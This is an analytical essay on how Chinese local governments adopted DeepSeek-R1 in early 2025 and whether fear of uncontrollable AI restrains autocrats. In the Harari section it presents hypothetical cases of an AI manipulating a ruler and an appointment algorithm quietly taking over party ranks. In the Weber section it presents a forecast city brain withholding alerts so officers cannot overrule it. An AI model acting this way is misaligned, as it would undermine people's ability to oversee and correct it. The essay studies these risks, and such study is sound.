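# The rapid adoption of DeepSeek by Chinese local governments and police in 2025

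## How DeepSeek spread through Chinese local governments in early 2025

In February and March 2025, dozens of Chinese local governments and a number of police bureaus announced that they had "deployed" DeepSeek-R1, a new Chinese language model. Some argue that autocrats deploy AI slowly because they fear it will escape their control. Whether the rush of early 2025 contradicts this argument depends largely on what these offices installed and what they meant by "deployed".

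### A model that a district office could install

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Before R1 answers, it writes out a chain of intermediate steps that the user can read. The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), explains how the developers produced this behaviour. In a first version, they gave an existing language model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, told it to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it when the answer was correct and in the right format. As training went on, the written reasoning grew longer and the model began to check and revise its work. For R1 itself, they added examples of readable, conversational reasoning and further training on writing and other general tasks. This further training probably mattered more than the mathematics to offices that mainly write notices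 and letters.

R1 also has open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers the model acquired in training and run it without DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows free copying, modification and commercial use. It claimed that R1 performed as well as o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI that customers could use only through online services. A district government could therefore use R1 without signing a contract with DeepSeek or asking its permission.

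R1 takes relatively little computing power to run for a model of its size. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them, about one eighteenth, are used to process each fragment of text, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek R1* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for AI models. The whole model must still be held in memory, which takes a server with several specialised chips. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, trained on R1's output, that run on much more modest machines. Chinese announcements therefore often specify the "full-blooded" version (满血版), meaning the one with all 671 billion parameters. An office that announced only "DeepSeek" may have installed one of the smaller models.

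Lin Ziyu (林, 2025) wrote in *DeepSeek大模型赋能政府数字化转型*, a Xiamen University slide deck for officials, that a government that wanted its own large model had previously needed around ten million yuan and half a year of adjustment, but that a ready-made server with eight AI chips could now support a team of 30 people in intensive use. Lin estimated that an entry-level machine for the full R1 cost 1.5 to 2.5 million yuan (roughly $200,000 to $350,000), and listed about thirty suppliers. Ma (2025) reported in *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* that a bill in the millions of yuan was still a high barrier for some local governments.

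R1 could also run on Chinese chips. Ben Jiang of the *South China Morning Post* reported that Huawei's cloud-computing unit and SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, worked through the Lunar New Year holiday to offer R1 on Huawei's Ascend hardware. This helped offices instructed to replace foreign technology with domestic products.

The places that moved fastest had already done much of the work. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had launched 34 government AI applications since 2024, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). Neighbouring Futian had run a government model built on Huawei's Pangu since July 2023 and released version 2.0, which added DeepSeek, in February 2025, according to *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況*, a research note for legislators by Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (立法會秘書處, 2025). In such places, "deploying DeepSeek"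 largely meant adding a better model to software that officials already had.

### Local deployment, networks and levels of government

Most of the announcements describe local deployment, in which the office runs the model on its own computers or its city's government cloud, so that its data does not go to DeepSeek. In the newspaper feature *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* (2025), Xi Wei, a deputy director of Longgang's data bureau, said the greatest benefit was that government data stayed inside the government's own domain, so officials could "boldly" hand it to the model for analysis. China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025) reports that the model in Ordos, a city in Inner Mongolia, operates entirely within the government's network and uploads nothing to the internet. Local deployment also lets an office switch the server off and prevents the developer from altering or withdrawing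 the copy remotely, but it does not make the model's answers more accurate.

On its own, R1 has no access to a district's unpublished rules or past cases, so installers usually attach a local knowledge base. When an official types a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the office's documents and passes them to the model with the question. Lin recommended this method to governments because it avoids the cost of retraining the model, keeps the documents in-house and reduces invented answers.

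The data a model can reach depends on the network it runs on. Chinese government offices do their unclassified work, such as permits, complaints and routine correspondence, on the government extranet, which links them to one another and is separated from the public internet by gateways. Classified work belongs on the government intranet, which has no physical connection to the extranet. The police use their own network for case files and population records. So when a city data bureau put R1 on the extranet and opened it to "all departments", that did not give the model access to state secrets or police databases. A police force that wanted R1 to read its case files had to bring a copy into its own network.

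China has four main levels of administration below the central government. The mainland has 31 provincial-level governments, including Beijing and three other large cities that rank as provinces. The second level consists of about 330 prefecture-level units, most of them cities, such as Foshan or Hohhot. These are divided into counties and urban districts (in Inner Mongolia, also "banners"), which are divided into townships and urban subdistricts. Longgang is a district, so it is at the third level, although it governs several million people.

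A public security bureau, the police authority of a city or county, is a department of the local government, which funds it. It also takes professional direction from the police authority one level up, in a chain that ends at the Ministry of Public Security. A mayor's enthusiasm for DeepSeek therefore did not determine what the city's police would do with it.

### From Longgang to Beijing

Longgang finished installing the full model in the early hours of 8 February, 19 days after its release and in the first week back from the Lunar New Year holiday, and put it online the same day. Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025) reported that it served over 20,000 civil servants, a figure that describes how many had access. By Lin's rule of thumb of one eight-chip server for 30 intensive users, Longgang would need more than 600 servers if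 all of them used the model heavily. Occasional use would take far fewer, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Longgang was planning for heavier use.

The city of Shenzhen followed. Its data bureau had the full model on the municipal government cloud by 10 February and, after testing, opened it to every agency in the city on 16 February, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Xinhua called Shenzhen the first city in the country to announce such a deployment, while EyeShenzhen claimed only that it was the first in Guangdong Province. EyeShenzhen's claim is safer because Suzhou, near Shanghai, had announced on 9 February that R1 was running on its public computing platform, though that platform rents out computing and storage and is not only for officials. On 18 February, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 DeepSeek-based "AI employees".

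By 17 February, Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, and Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had installed DeepSeek on their extranets (Jiang, Li and Yuan, *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*, 2025). The same week, Global Times reported in *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025) that Foshan was adding the model to its city management system and that Liaoning, a province in the north-east, had connected it to its 12345 hotline, which residents call with questions and complaints for their government.

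The model then spread to both lower and higher levels of government. Ordos offered access to its districts, banners and townships. On 26 February Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, added the full R1 to the office software of all its civil servants. On 4 March Beijing's municipal government began using DeepSeek in a 24-hour advice service for people registering a business, according to Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. A week later, local media reported that Anhui's provincial data bureau was hosting a deployment for government use, as Trivium China noted in *Anhui deploys DeepSeek in government applications* (2025).

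Nearly all of these dates come from the governments themselves, through state media. They are good evidence of when an office wanted to publicize that it had DeepSeek, but weaker evidence of when its staff began to rely on it.

### How many governments?

Three counts circulated in these weeks, and they do not measure the same thing.

The earliest count is from Jiang and colleagues, who found that at least eight cities had announced the integration of DeepSeek by 17 February. The figure comes from a newspaper and is based on cities' announcements.

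Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, counted 72 provincial and city governments that had adopted DeepSeek by early March. Thome, who reported the figure in English, described these governments as having "fully deployed" the model. If all 72 were at the provincial or prefecture level, they made up about a fifth of the governments at those levels. That is very fast adoption for a model seven weeks old, though about four fifths were not on the list. The count excludes districts such as Longgang.

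The largest and loosest count comes from *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, in which Li Bing, Ruan Xiaofeng and Wu Fang (李, 阮 and 吴) wrote that more than 100 "government units" had connected to DeepSeek, by what they called an incomplete tally. They work at the research institute of People's Zhongke, an AI company linked to the website of the *People's Daily*. A unit can be a single bureau or a hotline centre, so one city may contribute several, and "connected" includes offices that sent queries to a model on someone else's servers. The article has no date, but Lin's deck of 9 March reproduces its list of problems, and Thome cites what appears to be the same piece under the date of 24 February. The count of 100 is therefore probably older than the count of 72, so the three figures should not be read as a single rising trend. Li and colleagues also criticised some of the adoption, describing places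 that took up DeepSeek because others had and a few that exaggerated what they had done.

These counts do not include the central government. When Thome wrote, on 28 March, it had announced no adoption of its own, although the premier's work report that month had called for the wide application of large AI models across the country. Li and colleagues mention that several ministries used their company's customer-service program, which the company had linked to DeepSeek. They do not make clear whether the ministries' own copies used DeepSeek, and a supplier adding DeepSeek to its product is different from a ministry deciding to adopt it.

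### What the offices said the model was for

The civilian uses in the announcements fall into four types.

The most visible use is answering residents' enquiries. Shenzhen added an assistant to its public services app on a trial basis to answer questions about policies and procedures. It runs on DeepSeek and draws on more than 90,000 policy documents, 680,000 question-and-answer pairs and nearly 10,000 guides to official procedures. The Legislative Council Secretariat says the assistant was close to 90 percent accurate in testing. Roughly one answer in ten was therefore wrong, and residents read the assistant's replies directly.

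When a resident calls 12345, software turns the call into a written complaint, and DeepSeek proposes a category and the department that should handle it. Choosing the department can be difficult because many complaints concern several at once. The head of the technical department at Liaoning's hotline told Ma that staff sorting complaints by hand had picked the right lead department about 85 percent of the time, and that with DeepSeek the figure was over 95 percent. Liaoning's claim about speed is less trustworthy. On 19 February Global Times reported that the hotline expected to organise data 20 times faster than people could, and by 5 March the local government was saying it had already achieved this. Meizhou, in Guangdong, reported smaller gains that are easier to believe. Waiting times fell from 32 seconds to 23, and the time operators took to resolve a call fell from 254 seconds to 194,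 according to Global Times' *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025).

Drafting is probably the use closest to officials' everyday work. Haizhu's assistant writes first drafts of official documents, continues or polishes unfinished ones, and produces summaries. Wei Jingwen (卫, 2025), in *AI公文辅助助手上线 “AI合伙人”上岗*, reported the district's claim that it had kept the error rate in document handling within 5 percent, but did not say what counted as an error. Mistakes in a draft do little harm if an official reads it before it is sent out.

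Decision support is the broadest and vaguest of the four types of use. Linyi, a city in Shandong Province, added DeepSeek to a digital government system that compiles credit profiles of companies for banks to use when considering loans. Xinhua reported that the profiling system had produced more than 14,000 profiles and helped banks approve loans worth 3.66 billion yuan, but those totals count from the system's introduction, so they do not show what DeepSeek added. Other cities mostly described what the model could do. Changsha, for instance, said its version could analyse data from across the city to spot fire hazards and traffic jams, and assist those commanding the response. Decision support is the type of use where a model's errors would matter most if they influenced what a government does to people, and it is also the type for which the announcements of early 2025 give the fewest details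 about systems in operation.

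## The argument that fear of uncontrollable AI holds autocrats back

Sorting complaints and drafting letters hardly look like work that an autocrat would be afraid to give to a machine. The argument that autocrats hold back from AI starts elsewhere, with the people who work for them. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Autocrats have mostly lost power to their own subordinates, and only rarely to popular revolts.
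2. They keep subordinates in line through fear, and nobody can frighten software.
3. Autocrats understand this.
4. They therefore deploy AI more slowly than they otherwise would.

Even if the argument is right about history and AI, rulers may not see the danger or act on it.

### Harari on dictators and their subordinates

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known source for the claims about history and machines. He has made them in his book *Nexus*, in interviews, and in the WIRED article "Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms". In Noema's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he pointed out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He makes the same point about Soviet leaders in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. Harari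 gives examples rather than a count, but Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964, fits the pattern.

On this view, AI is a dangerous subordinate for an autocrat because he cannot control it through fear. "How do you terrorize an AI?" Harari asked the political scientist Ian Bremmer in a 2024 conversation, GZERO's *Why the world isn't fair*. A ruler cannot send it to the Gulag or kill its family. Officials know they may be punished for departing from the party line in public, so they censor themselves even in situations that no rule covers. Threats do not work on a chatbot, so the state has to shape its answers in advance and cannot rely on fear to prevent unwanted answers in situations it did not anticipate.

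But a government can switch software off, test a copy of it under thousands of conditions, retrain it, or go back to last month's version, none of which it can do to a general. A district that runs R1 on its own server can do all of this. Software's immunity to fear therefore matters only if a system becomes able to evade these measures, or if the people in charge stop wanting to use them.

Harari also argues that an AI could gain power in an autocracy by manipulating its ruler. In the United States, he told Spotmedia, an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. In a centralised regime, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Such an AI would never have to disobey an order, because it would influence which orders the ruler gave.

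Harari described a Chinese version in June 2020, in a conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Barmé (2020) published the transcript in *Viral Alarm*. In Harari's scenario, the Communist Party lets an algorithm appoint its local officials. The algorithm tracks party members and learns from the results, and before long everyone trusts it, though nobody understands why it promotes one person over another. If the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, later wants its power back, it will find the lower ranks already filled with the algorithm's appointees. Harari offered this as an idea for a science-fiction novel. He said the only thing missing was enough trust from the people higher up. He thought an authoritarian regime would easily supply it, because only a handful of people need convincing and they already believe that somebody at the centre should collect all the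 information and decide.

If rulers are inclined to trust AI too much, as Harari suggests, they should adopt it quickly, so his work is poor evidence that autocrats hold back. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to his book, quotes his description of dictators as "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". In the Noema interview he advised rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro, "Don't rush to embrace AI." That advice would have little point if they were already holding back. He also described a motive for rushing, the hypothesis that AI favours dictatorships because it lets one centre process more information than human officials could.

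Harari did once attribute the fear to actual rulers. When Bremmer suggested that the problem of uncontrollable subordinates was one reason China regulates AI more strictly, Harari answered, "Yeah, they're terrified," but neither man gave any evidence.

### Who claims that rulers see the danger and hold back

Elon Musk claims to have seen the fear at first hand. He said he had warned senior leaders during a visit to China in May 2023 that a digital superintelligence could usurp the party's power, as Butts reported that July in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*. "I think that did resonate," Musk said, as quoted by Tangermann in *Wake Up Sheeple*. This is Musk's impression, and none of the leaders has confirmed it.

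Max Tegmark, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in advanced AI development. In CNBC's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024), he retold Musk's story and added that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month after the meeting. He concluded that even if the United States did not exist, the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outsmart humans, "because they want to be in control".

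The dates of China's AI rules do not support the story about Musk's warning. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a history written for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer and Sheehan 2025), dates the rules on recommendation algorithms to March 2022 and those on deepfakes to January 2023. The first draft of the rules on generative AI appeared in April 2023. If Musk gave his warning in May, all of these came before it. The final version of the generative AI rules, issued in July, was softer than the draft because Chinese scholars and companies had objected. A frightened government would more likely have made the rules stricter.

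Tegmark's conclusion is also narrower than the claim that fear of uncontrollable AI holds autocrats back, because it is about building AGI. A government could refuse to build a machine that outsmarts its leaders and still give every official a chatbot. The fear would slow deployment in general only if it extended to ordinary systems, and Tegmark does not argue that it does.

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, rejected even the narrower version of the argument. She told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its own AI out of fear for party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology may do at home. The comparison with the internet is a good one for chatbots, which the party can filter much as it filters websites, but it is weaker for AI systems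 that take actions, because the internet could not do an official's job.

The one real precedent for the party cutting down something that had grown too powerful is its treatment of Jack Ma's finance company, Ant Group. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) recounts that regulators stopped Ant's stock-market listing and forced it to restructure, while Ma in effect went into hiding. The episode shows that Beijing will bear a large economic cost to remove a rival centre of power. But the method worked because Ant had an owner whom officials could frighten, so it is weak evidence of how they see a technology that has no one inside it to frighten.

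### Four fears that are easy to confuse

"Beijing is afraid of AI" can mean at least four things, and each would affect an office installing DeepSeek differently.

| Fear | What would go wrong | Main remedy | What it means for an office using R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content control | The model gives an answer that the party forbids | Filter the training data; test and block answers | Matters most where residents read the answers |
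| Leaks | Data or know-how reaches outsiders | Keep data, machines and staff inside | Local deployment removes much of the worry |
| Plain error | The model is wrong | A person checks the output | Local deployment does not help |
| Loss of control | The system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it | Limit what the system can do; keep a way to halt it | Slight while the model only drafts and suggests |

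The evidence is strongest for content control. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an article headlined "China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule", whose opening paragraphs Slashdot reproduces under the same title. They describe a worry that chatbots' responses could lead people to question party rule, rather than the fear of uncontrollable AI that the headline seems to suggest. To prevent this, rules formalised that November require companies to filter politically sensitive material out of training data and put their chatbots through an ideological test before release. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which draws on the *Journal*'s reporting, adds that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

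The *Journal*'s account is good evidence that the party regards chatbots as politically dangerous, but poor evidence that it expects to lose control of them. In this account, Beijing fears the people who read a chatbot's answers, and AI is another source of forbidden speech, like a newspaper or a social network. A model could pass the ideological test perfectly and still resist being shut down, and a model that states a forbidden fact about Tiananmen may otherwise be fully under its operators' control.

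Even this fear had eased somewhat before DeepSeek's success. The number of generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan take as a sign of growing confidence that the state can control what the models write. They suggest that one reason is that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip does far less damage than a social media post that millions share. Concern about content can also speed up adoption. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) cites analysts who saw Chinese AI regulation turning increasingly towards using the technology for those purposes.

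The Chinese authorities' treatment of DeepSeek itself shows their fear of leaks. According to Singer and Sheehan, some of the company's staff reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet its leaders and told headhunters to leave its employees alone. These are old methods of controlling people, and they suggest that Beijing regards the technology as too valuable to lose, which is different from regarding it as too dangerous to use. The offices that adopted R1 show the same fear by preferring local deployment.

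There is less evidence that ordinary AI errors have affected national politics. The April 2023 draft rules required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible, and regulators then softened the draft. Shenzhen let residents try its policy assistant despite the errors it had made in testing. A ruler may also care less about errors than the people harmed by them do. When offenders are rare, for instance, a program that predicts crime will mostly flag innocent people, who suffer the consequences. Some members of the Chinese elite do worry about quality. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes sceptics who see wasted resources and inefficiency in how local governments carry out AI policy, as well as broader concerns about labour and safety.

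### What Beijing has said about human control

The whole argument depends on the last of the four fears, loss of control. Chinese leaders have spoken about it, though usually in general terms. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In July 2024 a major meeting of the party's leadership called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. In April 2025, while local governments were still installing R1, Xi Jinping warned a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, a phrase that could refer to any or all of the four fears. DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* notes that the session was only the Politburo's second on AI, after one in 2018, and that the fullest public account of it is a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

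The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, made the argument about catastrophe to Xi in Beijing in July 2023. It described China's elite as split over AI. Scientists were the most worried about losing control of AI. Singer and Sheehan found that by 2024 a growing number of senior academics and experts close to the government were calling for action on it, but that progress remained largely limited to that community. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical specialists and China sent a delegation more focused on foreign affairs, and the talks stalled.

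Concern about losing control of AI gained more institutional support around the time of R1's release. Sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments, and a few weeks later a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presented itself as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. Official interest in loss of control was therefore growing in the same months that local governments were rushing to install DeepSeek. The two trends are more compatible than they may seem, because a demand for human control is a condition on how people use AI, and an office can meet it by having an official sign off on each decision while still adopting AI quickly.

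Later evidence is mixed. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers and the public were highly optimistic about AI. In the same month, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the central government's tone on AI in its new five-year plan "remarkably subdued". That tone could reflect any of the four fears, or none of them. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, writes that fear of AI displacing workers has risen sharply over two years and appears to have reached high-level party officials.

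### Carnegie's cycle of control and growth

In Singer and Sheehan's account, China's leaders loosen the rules on technology to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020 there was plenty of money and little regulation. The government then cracked down on technology companies, at a time when Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition and the economy seemed able to absorb the damage. It relaxed the rules again after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 how far China had fallen behind, when the economy was also in trouble.

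This pattern does not fit well with the claim that fear of uncontrollable AI holds autocrats back. Language models became far more capable between 2022 and early 2025, so a government with that fear should have grown more cautious over those years, but Beijing grew less cautious. Singer and Sheehan quote the title of an analysis of the period by the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Some officials in the *Journal*'s account similarly worried that too much regulation would condemn China to the second tier. Fear of falling behind encourages faster deployment, so the claim holds only if fear of losing control is stronger.

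DeepSeek disrupted the cycle because China's AI companies looked strong while its economy remained weak. Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which would influence Beijing more. Their history is mainly about how Beijing treats companies and public content, so it offers only indirect guidance on how the state will use AI in its own offices.

### What the claim predicts for DeepSeek

If fear of losing control does hold autocrats back, three things should be visible in the spread of R1.

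If fear of uncontrollable AI holds autocrats back, Chinese government offices should have been slow to adopt DeepSeek. The fairest comparison is with organisations that could use the model just as well but have no political power to lose, such as Chinese companies. Government offices should also have taken time to test the model before opening it to their staff. A brief delay would be weak evidence of such fear, because procurement is slow everywhere.

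If the argument is right, police forces and other security bodies should adopt DeepSeek last, well after hotlines and business registries. A disloyal subordinate is most dangerous in an organisation that holds weapons and secret files, and army generals are near the top of Harari's list of usurpers. Fear of leaks could cause the same delay, because police files are sensitive. Late adoption by the police would therefore be weak evidence for the argument, while early adoption would count heavily against it.

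Officials should also be more cautious the more authority they give the system. They should be relaxed about a model that drafts letters, warier of one that recommends whom to investigate, and most reluctant to use one that acts without approval. Fear of ordinary mistakes would produce much the same pattern, but the safeguards would differ. An office worried about mistakes will test accuracy and have a person check the output, while one worried about losing control will restrict what the system can access, record what it does, and make sure that someone can stop it.

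Defenders of the claim can fall back on this prediction if the other two fail. They can argue that R1 mostly answered questions and wrote drafts in early 2025, so there was not yet much to fear. This defence is reasonable, but it reduces the claim to autocrats being slow to give AI power, rather than slow to adopt it in general. The reduced claim could not be tested until AI systems have some power.

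## The argument that the DeepSeek rush contradicts this

A regime that feared uncontrollable AI would presumably want to study a new system before its officials relied on it. R1 was weeks old when dozens of Chinese local governments installed it. DeepSeek's engineers could describe how they had trained the model, but nobody could fully explain why it gave one answer rather than another. R1 writes out its reasoning, but that text is also output from the network and may not reflect what led to the answer. Party officials nevertheless told their staff to consult the model when making decisions.

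The officials who gave these orders ran cities, districts and counties, but the claim about fear concerns the national leadership. A county party secretary has little reason to worry that AI will threaten the Politburo, and he may win favour by adopting it early. Local enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence about whether leaders in Beijing fear AI.

Beijing's conduct is better evidence. The party had stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing, and it could have stopped the installations with a single notice. Instead, according to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders encouraged local governments to accelerate AI deployment across critical infrastructure. On 17 February, in the middle of the rush, Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other entrepreneurs at an event meant to show support for private business. If the spread of R1 had alarmed China's leaders, they would probably have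 acted differently.

### The orders to officials

On 15 February, 26 days after R1's release, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan Province, attended a study session on DeepSeek led by a professor from Tsinghua University. An Wei, the city's party chief, urged them to master such models and "make full use of AI to support decision-making, analysis and problem-solving", The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* reported. The city's political research department gave its officials a training manual that said AI could help the department serve the party committee as "an adviser and assistant".

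Three days later, cadres in Laibin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, were told to use AI to "assist in decision-making, analysis and problem-solving", almost exactly An's words. The same day, Foshan's party newspaper wrote that DeepSeek could provide "intelligent support for government decision-making" now that it was part of the city's online service system. According to The Star, officials had never been urged to use a specific model when making decisions.

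Other local leaders went further. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* (2025) describes a district deputy secretary in Shaanxi Province who called AI adoption "not optional but mandatory" and said that those who used it well would seize the initiative. A county party secretary in Guangxi ordered cadres to download DeepSeek on their devices. He presumably meant the company's app, since the full R1 is far too large for a phone. The app sends each question to DeepSeek's servers, so the fear of leaks that led many offices to prefer local deployment does not seem to have deterred officials in this county.

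These orders show that local leaders were comfortable with the idea of AI helping with their decisions, but reveal little about how officials were supposed to use it. None of the reports names a decision that DeepSeek was to help with, or explains what an official should do when the model seemed wrong. An's speech also covered the city's industries and, as Jiang and colleagues reported, the use of short videos and livestreaming. The repetition of his phrase in Laibin suggests that it was already becoming a slogan. A leader may repeat a slogan without having considered the risks, which is different from judging them to be small.

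### What a "city brain" might decide

A "city brain" is a central system that combines a city's camera feeds, sensors and records to help run its services and policing. Alibaba deployed one in Hangzhou in 2016. Weber (2025) argues in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, that such systems have so far advised the authorities, and that language models that can reason will allow the systems to start acting on the party's behalf.

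Weber gives the example of a protest in rural Hangzhou. The city brain can alert the local police, show them where the nearest patrol cars are and offer options for responding. But if the protest stays below a certain threshold, the system might not send an alert, in order to save police resources. Withholding the alert gives the system more power than any recommendation would, because officers have no chance to overrule it.

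Weber expects AI police agents to come next. They might cancel a holiday booked by someone the state has confined to one area, phone activists after a protest to warn them against joining the next one, or question suspects and analyse their voices for signs of repentance. Officers would still have to confirm each action, but Weber thinks most would click "confirm" without much thought because the system had always worked.

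The essay is mostly a forecast. Weber does not report a city brain that runs on DeepSeek, and the protest is an illustration rather than a documented case. His history gives more support to those who doubt that Beijing is afraid. Chinese authorities had been connecting cameras and personal records to central AI systems for years before R1 existed, and technology experts hoped to join the city brains into regional and national ones. A government worried about an over-powerful machine would have had good reason to keep the city brains separate. Weber does think that failing to understand its own system of government would raise serious questions within the party, but on his account the worry would come after officials had grown dependent on the AI, too late to slow its adoption.

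### Drexel and Kelley's warning in 2023

The view that Beijing takes technological risk lightly is older than DeepSeek. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the case in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in May 2023. They compared AI in China to nuclear power in the Soviet Union, where a flawed reactor design, operators' mistakes and an authoritarian government's bungled response produced the Chernobyl disaster. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, they blamed a loose safety culture, a long record of mismanaged crises and a state that makes the public forget its disasters. Kelley also warned of "coming to rely on AI too much too fast", which is roughly what some people feared in early 2025.

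There was evidence against the essay even when it appeared. That week, Xi chaired a meeting that called for ensuring "the safety, reliability and ability to control AI", according to Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023). The essay also predates Chinese companies' safety commitments, so it is now better read as history than as a description of current policy.

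A deeper problem is that Drexel and Kelley were writing mainly about accidents, which seldom threaten a ruler's position. A government can be careless about accidents but extremely careful about anything that might remove it from power, as Soviet leaders were.

### The reply that DeepSeek was only an assistant

The best reply to this argument is that a ruler could fear powerful AI and still let every district install R1, because DeepSeek does nothing until someone uses it. The Shaanxi official who called AI mandatory also described DeepSeek as a tool, a "new hoe". The subordinates who overthrew emperors had soldiers, money or access to the palace, and a program that drafts letters has none of these. The Jamestown analysis similarly concludes that DeepSeek was meant to be the cadres' assistant, not their boss.

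Some official advice fits this reply. In September 2024, four months before R1's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China advised government departments and people working in public safety not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions. The party newspaper in Langfang, a city near Beijing, wrote in March 2025 that officials could rely on AI but should not depend on it. Thome reported that when Shenzhen introduced DeepSeek, the city assured the public that a professional team would remain available around the clock. But the Cyberspace Administration's concerns included false answers and models that nobody can explain, so its advice is at least as good evidence of a fear of ordinary mistakes as of a fear of losing control.

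The reply can also be applied so broadly that no evidence could disprove the claim. If a system counts as an assistant just because an autocrat has adopted it, no amount of adoption could show that autocrats are unafraid. To avoid this, defenders of the claim have to say in advance what would count as giving AI authority.

The official label of "assistance" is too broad to rely on. The Cyberspace Administration of China's national *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (October 2025) assign models a "supportive" role, but they also list tools that recommend how law enforcement officers should handle a case and encourage departments to explore AI agents.

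A better test is what happens when an official disagrees with the system. If she can ignore its suggestion without consequences, it is an assistant. It has some authority if she must justify her disagreement to a superior, if she never sees the cases it filtered out, or if she has to approve so many of its drafts that she stops reading them. The claim would be hard to defend if Beijing knowingly let AI systems acquire such authority over important matters and did little to limit it.

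### How advice becomes authority

China's courts were already using AI before DeepSeek. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reported that by 2022 software screened cases for references, recommended laws and drafted documents for judges across the country, and that the Supreme People's Court said AI had a role in every verdict. Judges had to consult the system and explain in writing if they rejected its advice, The Decoder reported. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* noted that the court's rules still required judges to make every ruling and treated the software's results as supplemental references. Even under those rules, judges had a reason to agree with the software, because only disagreeing required a written explanation.

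Luo (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, based on fieldwork and court documents, that judges must search for similar past cases, which an algorithm selects. If a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings, the system issues a warning, and the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. Judges at one court in Jiangsu Province called their platform, which can draft whole judgments from templates, "multiple-choice justice". The system clearly presses judges to follow earlier rulings, though Luo's short account does not measure how often they give way.

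The party has long regarded judges' discretion as a political risk, and here it uses software to reduce that discretion. A provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". This is some evidence against the argument that autocrats fear AI because they cannot frighten it, since an autocrat who distrusts human subordinates may welcome a machine that constrains them. But the software has authority over judges but not over the party, and the power the judges lose does not necessarily pass to it. Luo finds that court authorities often define what counts as a similar case, so much of that power passes to the judges' superiors.

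Advice can also gain authority when no rule protects it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives the example of the Hongwu Emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty and abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself. One man could not answer every report from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own. Approving a draft was much easier than rejecting it and working through the problem again, so in practice the draft became the decision.

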